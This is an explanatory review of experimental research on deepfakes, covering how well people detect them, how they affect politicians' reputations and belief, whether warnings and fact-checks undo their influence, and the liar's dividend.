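# How deepfakes affect belief, trust and the information ecosystem

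## What is a deepfake, and how are its effects measured?

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", the family of AI methods that made such forgeries practical. It appeared in November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual videos with people's faces swapped in without their consent. People soon worried about forged speeches by politicians too, which might persuade voters of something false and, if forgeries became common, might lead people to distrust genuine recordings. Researchers have since tested both concerns in experiments, but their results often seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things against different baselines.

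Definitions of "deepfake" vary. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 academic papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. About 95% of those described moving one person's identity onto another, as in a face swap. Only 6% covered people invented entirely by software.

A cheapfake is deceptive footage made without AI, through ordinary editing such as cutting, slowing or relabelling. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) to argue that deception has never needed advanced software. People can also be deceived by footage of a lookalike, or by real footage of one event labelled as another.

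### How the techniques differ

The older techniques start from a genuine recording and alter part of it. In a face swap, software learns one person's face and lays it over the face of somebody else, who supplies the movements. Lip-syncing keeps the face and redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. That soundtrack may be a voice clone, made either by text-to-speech, which turns typed words into speech in the target's voice, or by voice conversion, which turns a recording of one speaker into the voice of another. It can also come from a human mimic. For *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) made a deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, by recording a professional voice imitator and then using an app called Reface to change the lip movements in a real interview.

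Fully generated video needs no original footage. Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynthForensics* that a text prompt is enough to generate a fictional person, or a single photograph to animate a real one. This affects detection because a face swap can leave visible joins around the face, while a fully generated clip has none.

### Why researchers expected video to deceive

The expectation rests on two ideas from psychology. The realism heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people treat sights and sounds as closer to reality than written words, and so trust them more readily. Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in, and what feels easy tends to feel true. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence from other media that legible type, clear audio and even a photograph that proves nothing about the statement beside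 it affect how credible people find a message.

*Seeing Is Believing*, a 2021 field experiment with 180 people in India, presented false WhatsApp stories as text, audio or video and found that people believed the video most readily. The videos were not deepfakes, and in one of them somebody had only slowed the sound so that a politician seemed drunk.

Believing that a recording is genuine also differs from being persuaded by it. Hendrix (2021) reported that MIT researchers tested the two separately and found that video may be more believable than text without being much more persuasive. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* reports the same finding on persuasion.

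The realism heuristic also depends on the video looking right. Wegmann and colleagues took a seven-minute lesson about viruses and replaced the presenter's face, voice, or both with synthetic versions. Credibility fell, but the 365 viewers whose answers they analysed did not find the synthetic versions harder to process. Something other than processing difficulty made them wary, at least with the tools of 2023.

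### How well people tell real from fake

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants, mostly using speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The tests are now dated but remain a useful baseline. In one experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and about 85% from video with sound. Richer formats helped people catch the fakes, the opposite of what the realism heuristic predicts. Participants relied more on how the president spoke than on what he said. When the team rebuilt the fakes with 2023 software, people caught 83% of those with a mimic's voice but only 72% of those with text-to-speech.

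More recent tests use newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) matched 271 real clips of a person speaking with 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged five-second muted clips from this set. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes, with the AI versions made by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 viewers on several techniques, including text-to-video clips from Veo 3. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) tested sound alone, collecting 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game.

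| Test | Material | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Presidential speeches with sound, text-to-speech voices | 72% | 86% | 79% |
| Müller and Choong | Speech, audio only | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking, silent | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 63% | 62% |
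| Sarfraz and colleagues | Mixed scenes, silent, Veo 3 fakes only | 43% | 64% | 54% |

Guessing gives 50% in the last column. Shykula and colleagues' viewers called 53% of the fakes fake but only 24% of the real clips, whereas viewers who could not tell them apart would call both fake equally often. The paper therefore goes too far in describing the 53% as near chance and in its subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The subtitle does fit the results for some generators. When LTX 2.3 animated a still from a real video, viewers caught 25% of the results, almost the same rate at which they misjudged real clips. They caught 34% and 46% of the clips from the other two generators that worked from a still. The clips made from stills are the closest in the set to deepfakes in the strict sense, because they begin with a picture of a real person. The same volunteers caught 70% to 75% of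 the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of face swaps and animated or lip-synced faces.

Accuracy was higher in some recent tests. The 80 participants in *FakeParts* (2025) were right 75% of the time, on a set that included some obvious stylistic changes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants were right 81% of the time when asked whether the speaker was a particular named person.

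Sound was the cue that helped most in the work by Groh and colleagues, and all three silent-video tests in the table leave it out. The figure of "a little over 60%" therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate for someone watching with the volume on. But cloned voices have also improved, and Müller and Choong's listeners detected only 61% of those from commercial services.

The table has two columns of results because one alone can mislead. Müller and Choong compared their listeners with those in a similar game from 2021. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. Measuring only accuracy on fakes would have missed that drop, though part of it may reflect different material, since some of the real recordings came from newer collections. The crowd workers in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* showed the opposite pattern, rarely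 doubting authentic videos but missing many manipulated ones. Xue and colleagues therefore separate sensitivity (the ability to tell real clips from fake ones) from response tendency (a leaning towards one answer whatever the clip).

Detection tests probably overstate how well people spot deepfakes, since participants know they are looking for fakes. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers first answered questions about how likeable a video was and only then judged whether the person in it was real. They were right 51% of the time. The least accurate participants also overestimate their ability. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%.

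### Five different outcomes

Experiments can measure more than whether people spot a fake. Suppose a deepfake appears to show a mayor, Ruth Calder, telling a colleague that families in a flooded district "should have bought higher up". A resident called Daniel notices that her mouth lags behind the words, and when a researcher asks how authentic the clip is, he gives it 2 out of 7. His rating measures the clip's credibility, which is how far viewers think a clip is authentic or that the event it shows happened.

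Daniel is then asked to rate the mayor. He gives her a 3, but would have given her a 4 without the clip. This one-point drop is an attitude effect, a change in how viewers rate the person shown, whether or not they believe the clip. Daniel can rate her lower without believing the clip. It may have reminded him how slowly the flood relief came, or he may think that she never said those words but is the sort of person who would.

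Uncertainty means not knowing whether a claim is true, and researchers often measure it by counting "don't know" answers. It differs from low credibility because a viewer can be quite sure that a clip is fake. Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them. Trust in news is a broader concept that covers how far viewers rely on news in general, or on news in their social media feeds, after seeing a deepfake.

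Discernment is the ability to tell real clips from fake ones. Measuring it requires counting both fake clips judged real and real clips judged fake, so Daniel's verdict on one clip isn't enough. If he calls every video fake, he will be right about the mayor's video but will have no discernment.

### Survey experiments and standardised effects

Most of the evidence on these outcomes comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, assign them at random to groups, show each group a different version of some material and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from either the material or chance. Statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers normally tell participants at the end what was fake.

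Weikmann and colleagues used this method with 802 Austrians. One group saw the genuine interview, in which von der Leyen talks about Christian values in Europe. A second saw the deepfake, in which she says that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. A third saw a cheapfake, and a fourth saw the genuine clip with a false caption. The deepfake was the least credible of the four. Even so, its viewers rated von der Leyen's integrity lower than viewers of the genuine clip did, at an average of 3.54 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

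To compare a gap like this with results on other scales, researchers convert it into a standardised effect, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the scores, meaning their standard deviation. Here the spread was 1.75, so

*d* = (4.06 − 3.54) / 1.75 ≈ 0.30.

Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the genuine clip would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the deepfake about 58% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.06 to 0.98 points. The deepfake also scored lower than the genuine clip on credibility, and that difference was larger, with a *d* of 0.63.

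The averages do not prove that viewers who disbelieved the deepfake still thought less of von der Leyen because of it, as Daniel did of his mayor. Most of the fall in her ratings may come from people who believed the clip, and its low credibility from people who did not. Comparing believers with doubters afterwards does not resolve this, because the two groups probably differed before they watched anything.

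### Compared with what?

The size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group saw. In an invented experiment on the mayor's clip, five groups rate her on a seven-point scale, and the ratings have a spread of 1.5. Her average rating is 4.5 among people who saw nothing, 4.7 among people who saw a genuine video of her discussing the flood, 4.0 among those who read the fabricated remark as text, 3.9 among those who saw the deepfake, and 4.2 among those who saw the deepfake after a notice that it was fake.

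Compared with no exposure, the deepfake produces a drop of 0.6 points, or a *d* of 0.40. This comparison shows whether the deepfake's circulation does any harm, which is what a campaign manager would want to know. It cannot separate the effect of the video from the effect of the remark, which might have done the same damage if it had spread as a rumour.

Comparing the deepfake with the authentic video gives a larger difference, 0.8 points or a *d* of 0.53. This comparison measures what the falsification changes when viewers see the same woman in the same setting. Weikmann and colleagues used it, as did Dobber and colleagues in their experiment with a Dutch politician. Part of the difference may come from the authentic video, which improved the mayor's standing in this example.

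Compared with the same claim in text, the deepfake's extra harm falls to 0.1 points (*d* = 0.07). This comparison, which Barari and colleagues made with both text and audio, isolates what video adds to a false claim. A report could therefore correctly cite this one experiment as evidence that deepfakes damage reputations or that they are no worse than text.

People who knew the clip was fake rate the mayor 0.3 points higher than people who saw the deepfake without a notice, so the notice helped. But they still rate her 0.3 points lower than people who saw nothing. This remaining gap is continued influence, the effect that false content still has on judgement after people are told it is false. Measuring it is also the nearest an experiment can come to Daniel's case, because the researchers decide who learns that the clip is fake, rather than leaving it to viewers' own suspicions. Clark and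 Lewandowsky built their experiments around warnings of this kind.

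## Do deepfakes change what people believe about the person shown?

Deepfakes can change what people believe about the person shown, though usually by a modest amount. In the main experiments, people who watched a damaging deepfake of a politician rated that politician lower than did people who watched something harmless, sometimes even when they doubted the clip. Researchers disagree about whether a video does more harm than the same lie in writing, and about how much of the harm a warning or a fact-check can undo.

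Experts tend to consider video the most threatening format. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from different formats on a seven-point scale, and video deepfakes averaged 6.19, compared with 5.57 for text. The experiments only partly support that ranking.

### An invented scandal in a news feed

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports two linked experiments from autumn 2020. In the first, Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Most of the feeds also contained an item attacking Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had run in the primary. To invent a scandal, the researchers hired a professional Warren impersonator and filmed her in a kitchen. According to Nieman Lab, they kept her lines plausible and modelled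 them on remarks that Democratic politicians had let slip near live microphones.

Some participants got a fake political scandal as a deepfake video, and others got it as audio, text or a skit that openly featured an impersonator. The remaining groups saw a real attack advertisement or no attack at all. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, based on final figures from 5,724 respondents.

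The effect on attitudes is less clear-cut than these credibility rates. The deepfake lowered opinions of Warren, but according to the published paper it did so only slightly more than audio or text, by a margin that could be due to chance. Nieman Lab quotes figures from the preprint, an earlier version whose deception rates differed a little from the final ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower than people who saw no attack, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the text. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 2.9-point gap about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether video does more damage than text or the same amount.

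In the second experiment, the same people judged eight news clips, some real and some fake, and their success varied greatly by clip. Only 21% recognized as fake a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Lucas inferred that the more controversial a faked event is, the less credible it becomes and the less scandal it can cause. But lower credibility limits scandal only if people have to believe a clip before it affects them, and later experiments cast doubt on that.

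Party loyalty distorted judgements of the real clips more than judgements of the fakes. Half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats accepted a genuine address in which Trump urged caution about COVID-19.

### A joke about the crucifixion

People often cite a smaller Dutch experiment as the main evidence that deepfakes do damage reputations. In October 2019, for *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues altered five seconds of a television interview with a leading politician of the Dutch Christian Democrats (CDA). They cloned his voice and redrew his lips so that he seemed to say, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." About half of the 278 participants saw the deepfake,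 and the rest saw the original five seconds. The researchers recruited extra Christians, who made up roughly half of the sample, because they expected the joke to offend Christians most.

People who watched the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.62 among those who watched the original. The effect size (*d*) was about 0.30, similar to what Weikmann and colleagues found for Ursula von der Leyen. Ratings of his party were 4.46 and 4.76 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

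The original clip contained no joke, so the gap of 0.31 points combines the effect of the joke with the effect of seeing him make it. Dobber and colleagues still suggest that deepfakes may be more powerful than false news articles or Russian trolls on Twitter, because two earlier American studies found that those had no effect. But the American studies examined what people came across in everyday internet use, whereas every participant in the Dutch group had to watch the clip and rate the politician straight afterwards.

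The paper also makes a claim about microtargeting, which means sending a message only to people whose personal data suggest they will respond to it. The researchers simulated this by treating the Christians as the target group. They predicted that the deepfake would affect the target group more, but with the group defined this way, it did not. Non-religious viewers rated the politician significantly lower after the deepfake (4.15 against 4.62), while the Christians' ratings differed by only about 0.1 points.

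Dobber and colleagues then narrowed the target group to Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the CDA. This left 14 people who saw the deepfake and 10 who saw the original. The deepfake group rated the politician 4.72, against 5.43 in the other group. The reported *p* was .04, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap 4% of the time. That figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about .08, above the usual cut-off of .05. The deepfake group also rated the party lower (6.07 against 7.30), and that difference is significant in a two-sided test, at about .03.

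Even so, the evidence for amplification is thin. The researchers did not test whether the drop was larger in the targeted group than among everyone else, which they would have needed to do to show that targeting strengthens a deepfake. The targeted group was so small that the true drop, estimated at 0.71 points, could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 1.5, a range that includes the 0.31 for the whole sample. The published averages also imply that the other 36 CDA voters rated the politician about 0.4 points higher after the deepfake than after the original. Nobody predicted that, and it looks like noise from splitting a small sample.

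### When video did more damage than text

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that format matters. Its 2,085 participants saw fabricated material implicating an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards the politician, while text-only fakes did no substantial damage. Cheapfakes, which are made without AI, did as much damage as deepfakes, so the harm came from the video format rather than from AI.

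The results of Dan's experiment and Barari and colleagues' Warren study agree more than their seemingly contradictory conclusions suggest. The often-cited 42% from the Warren study concerns whether people thought the scandal was real, whereas Dan's result concerns what they thought of the politician. The Warren preprint also measured opinions of the politician, and video appeared to do more harm than text, as in Dan's experiment, but the result was too uncertain to count as a finding.

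The kind of scandal may explain some of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Warren's supposed offence was something she said, and a headline can convey a remark almost completely. A written allegation of corruption or a sexual affair leaves the reader wanting proof, which a video seems to supply. Dan also used several different messages, so her result depends less on the details of any one of them. Opinions of Warren were also unusually hard to change. By autumn 2020 Americans had watched her campaign for the presidency, and one more item in a feed was unlikely to shift the settled views many had of her. The real stories around that item would also have diluted its effect in every format, making differences between formats harder to detect. These explanations are all plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to choose among them.

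The wider literature is also divided. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research published up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers, only six of which compared deepfakes with another format such as text. Four of the six found no advantage for deepfakes; two of these tested whether people came to "remember" events that never happened, and two tested credibility. The other two found deepfakes more vivid and more credible than text, although in one of them the deepfake came with text attached, so its viewers received more material. Because the comparisons mostly measured memory and credibility, they provide little evidence about reputations, where Dan found a difference.

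More recent studies have not settled whether deepfakes mislead people more than text does. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year undergraduate quickly made political deepfakes with easily available online tools, and 443 people were shown the fabrications as video, audio or text. The targets included two leading Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The deepfakes created false memories of scandals and in some cases cut stated voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. By contrast, *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* reports that deepfakes about cancer prevention misled people more than the same disinformation in writing. Health is the one field in which the 54 experts ranked text as the greater threat.

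### Damage without belief

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, tested whether deepfakes do harm only by deceiving people, in which case the harm should shrink as viewers become more suspicious. The experiment included more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands and used deepfakes of politicians saying things very out of character. Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat in Congress, appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme speech against immigrants. The researchers surveyed participants three times over about a week in 2021 and compared those who saw a deepfake with those who saw a genuine political address (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations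 even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026).

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their ratings of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Ratings fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand, perhaps because those who disliked them already gave ratings near the bottom of the scale. The earlier Dutch study found the reverse pattern, with CDA voters giving almost the same ratings whether they had seen the crucifixion joke (4.89) or not (4.95). This may be because a mild joke is easier to forgive than a speech that contradicts the reasons for supporting someone.

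People may rate a deepfake as unbelievable without suspecting that it was manipulated. When Dobber and colleagues asked people why they had rated the crucifixion clip as lacking authenticity or credibility, only 12 of 84 mentioned possible manipulation. Others had a low opinion of the politician or of politics in general; one wrote, "Nothing in politics is credible." A viewer disgusted by Pelosi's supposed words could likewise call the video unbelievable without thinking it was fake. As with the von der Leyen deepfake, the averages alone cannot show that the people who doubted the video were the ones it swayed.

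Two results from the experiment provide better evidence that participants' opinions of the politician did not depend on whether they believed the video. Reading a fact-check straight after the video made participants less likely to believe the footage, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. Among the Americans, a second viewing lowered opinions of the politician further without making the clip any more believable.

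NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a survey of 8,070 people in which repeated exposure was associated with greater belief. People who had already seen a viral deepfake of the television personality Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim that she manipulates people online for money. But exposure was not randomly assigned, and the people who had seen the deepfake may have been more receptive from the start.

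The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the final survey. This result is useful because none of the 22 papers reviewed by Ching and colleagues had followed viewers over time. The reviewers had raised the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which a message gains influence because people remember it but forget why they dismissed it. Over these few days, however, the influence shrank. A real campaign might renew the damage by circulating the clip again, and the recovery would come too late if an election were held first. The deepfakes did not change participants' wider political beliefs. Americans who watched Pelosi appear to excuse the Capitol riot, for example, became no more sympathetic to it.

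### What a warning can undo

The failed fact-check is an example of continued influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on this effect, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video that appeared to be secretly filmed, in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admits to taking a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The third experiment used a video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, who admits she was seen eating meat.

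Before watching the deepfake, some participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, all participants rated whether the person was guilty on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

| What participants saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with the confession drowned out | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |
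| Deepfake with a specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Genuine confession, no warning | – | 2.18 | 2.00 |

A dash marks a group that the experiment did not include. In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated the person's guilt at 2.14, almost the same as the rating for the genuine confession. The deepfake raised perceived guilt by 2.43 points over the control clip, and the warning removed about 60% of that increase. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

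People who did not accept the warning accounted for only some of the clip's remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the clip was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, and 28 of them relied on what Carter said in the clip to conclude that he was guilty.

Clark and Lewandowsky point out a difficulty in interpreting this result, which they call "nested fiction". John Carter exists only in the story given to participants, which contains little besides the video. In ordinary life, a forged confession gives no reason to think that someone took a bribe, but participants judging a made-up character may accept the confession as part of the plot. They cannot rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested such confusion. The experiment with Pelosi and Buma avoids the problem because both are real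 people about whom viewers already knew a good deal.

In a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested whether discrediting the speaker would make warnings more effective. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, using a fictional hit-and-run. This time the deepfake showed a witness naming a local politician as the driver. In one experiment, the researchers gave her either a British or an Indian accent. The Indian-accented version was more persuasive, possibly because listeners are worse at noticing flaws in a synthetic voice when the accent is unfamiliar. The researchers had expected prejudice to make it less persuasive.

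In the other experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered the politician's perceived guilt, which left less of the deepfake's effect for the warning to remove. Together, the two measures cut that effect by only about half, compared with a respected witness and no warning. Real-world labels may achieve less, because participants saw the warning alone on their screens for at least five seconds.

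Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using the accusation because they dislike gaps in their account of what happened. Someone who hears about a hit-and-run forms a mental account that includes a driver. A warning that the witness is fake removes that driver without identifying another. If this explanation is right, a correction should work better when it includes what really happened.

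That may help to explain why fact-checks had such different effects in two of the experiments. In Dan's study, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician and in some cases eliminated it. In the experiment with Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks lowered belief in the footage but did not reduce the reputational damage, and general advice on spotting false news, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect. Dan's fakes alleged misconduct, so a reader who learns that there was no bribe or affair no longer has a reason to think less of the politician. By Petrova's account, the other fact-checks refuted the *statements* in the videos point by point. Showing that a claim about immigrants is wrong does not show that the man in the video never made it. This explanation is a conjecture based on the two designs, and differences in the politicians or the severity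 of the clips could also be responsible.

Full disclosure has worked at least once. After the experiment with the undergraduate's homemade deepfakes, the researchers told participants exactly what was fake, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Few people who see a deepfake online will get such a thorough explanation from its creator.

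## Do deepfakes make people doubt real footage and trust the news less?

People become more inclined to doubt real footage, but experiments have found little sign that deepfakes lower trust in the news. Most of the doubt researchers have measured came from talk about deepfakes, such as a general warning or a false claim that a real video is fake, rather than from watching one.

### One Obama video, cut three ways

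The idea that deepfakes mainly spread uncertainty comes largely from an experiment Vaccari and Chadwick published in 2020. Its 2,005 participants resembled the British adult population. The experiment used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice and mouth movements, and the video switches partway through to a split screen that shows him doing it.

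One group saw only the four seconds containing the insult. A second group saw the first 26 seconds, which open with the fake Obama saying that enemies can now make anyone seem to say anything and end with the insult. The third group watched the full 70 seconds, including the reveal. Everyone then answered the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?"

| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
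|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Vaccari and Chadwick counted "yes" as deception and "don't know" as uncertainty. People who had just seen Peele perform the voice answered "yes" about as often as people who had not, so many of the "yes" answers probably had little to do with believing the clip. "Don't know" answers were eight to nine percentage points more common after the two deceptive cuts, a statistically significant difference.

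The researchers then asked how much people trusted political news on social media, with four possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". They estimated the effect of the deceptive cuts in two steps. Seeing one of them raised the chance of a "don't know" answer by 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. People who answered "don't know" scored 0.175 points lower on trust than others who had reported the same trust before the video. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, meaning the part of the effect that runs through uncertainty:

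0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015.

The part of the effect that did not operate through uncertainty was +0.005, so the total effect was −0.015 + 0.005 = −0.010, a hundredth of a point on a four-point scale. Average trust was 0.67 and 0.71 after the two deceptive cuts and 0.71 after the full video, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The indirect effect is statistically significant, and Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may lower trust by sowing uncertainty. Even apart from the effect's size, this is weak evidence, because every group saw the deepfake and the experiment cannot show what people would have answered without it. The deepfake may have added doubt, or the reveal may have removed doubt that people already had. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that their result could equally mean that the full video raised trust by reducing uncertainty.

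The second step of the calculation is also weak because the researchers randomly assigned which video people saw, but not whether they were uncertain. Someone who pays little attention to politics might be more likely both to answer "don't know" and to distrust political news online. Uncertainty was unrelated to how much people had trusted such news beforehand, which rules out earlier distrust as the explanation, but other explanations remain possible.

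The word "ever" also makes the answers hard to interpret. A viewer could be sure that the clip was fake and still not know what Obama has called Trump in private. Vaccari and Chadwick argue that this would inflate "don't know" answers equally in all three groups, so the groups can still be compared. Even so, those answers are a poor measure of doubt about the video itself. The experiment also cannot show whether deepfakes make people doubt real footage, because no participants watched any.

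### What a warning does to a genuine video

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested genuine footage. In two American experiments in 2020, some participants saw a video under a notice that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The notice contained no claim about the video itself.

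The first experiment, with 1,396 people, used an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. The notice raised agreement by 0.5 points among people watching the deepfake (*d* = 0.3) and by 0.73 points among those watching the real recording (*d* = 0.5). The increase was larger for the real recording, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

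The second experiment used a genuine 2002 debate clip of a real politician, the Republican Mitt Romney, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants included in the analysis all knew his party, so the promise should have surprised them. The notice raised agreement that the clip was fake by 0.26 points (*d* = 0.2). It also reduced the share of people who said, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

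The notice did little to help people tell the deepfake from the genuine Romney clip. The share of people who called the video a deepfake rose from 24% to 35% for both. In the terms that Xue and colleagues use for detection tests, the notice changed people's response tendency without improving their sensitivity.

This is good evidence that a warning can discredit a real video, but the conditions made that result more likely. The notice sat directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably take it as a hint about that clip. Both videos also showed something unexpected, which is when a suggestion of fakery is most plausible. People usually hear about deepfakes in the news hours or weeks before they see a surprising video, and Ternovski and colleagues did not test whether the suspicion lasts that long. They also caution that their notice imitated alarmist coverage, and that training people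 to spot deepfakes might work better.

### A fake bridge collapse

A forgery can also reduce trust because people believe it. For *False failures, real distrust* (2025), Ahmed, Masood and colleagues showed people in the United States and Singapore a picture of a collapsed bridge in their own country, presented as a social media post. They call the pictures deepfakes, but these were AI-generated still images of an event, not videos of a person speaking or acting. A control group in each country saw nothing. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

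Among the 303 Americans, average distrust was 3.48 after seeing the picture and 3.19 without it (*d* = 0.24, *p* = .04). Among the 310 Singaporeans, there was no real difference (2.46 with the picture and 2.51 without it). Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because Singaporeans already trust their government more, rarely see infrastructure fail and know their small country well enough to recognise an invented collapse. But a significant result in only one country does not establish that the picture's effect differs between the two. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the effects about 8% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

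The researchers did not ask whether participants believed that the bridge had fallen. Participants who believed it had a reason to think less of whoever maintains the bridges, and a false written report might have given them the same reason. So the American result is better read as possible damage to the government's reputation, like the damage to politicians in the fabricated-scandal experiments, than as evidence that people stopped trusting what they see.

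### The liar's dividend

When people know that video can be forged, a guilty person caught on a genuine recording can more easily pass it off as a deepfake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this benefit the liar's dividend and pointed out that it should grow as public education about deepfakes succeeds. Ternovski and colleagues' notice did make people doubt genuine video, as this argument predicts, but their results do not show that a politician would gain from the doubt.

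Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested that directly in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. They distinguished two strategies, which they call informational uncertainty and oppositional rallying. In the first, the politician says that nobody can tell what is true any more, so that people who want to be accurate suspend judgement. In the second, the politician blames opponents for inventing the story, so that supporters have a reason to rally behind the politician.

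Participants learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one that used one of the two strategies. Finally, they said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

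The lie increased support for the politician when the story was presented as text. In the two experiments that used both formats, informational uncertainty raised support by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations, and oppositional rallying raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first of these experiments, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Blaming opponents raised support most among the politician's own party (0.28), as expected, but it also raised support among members of the other party (0.17).

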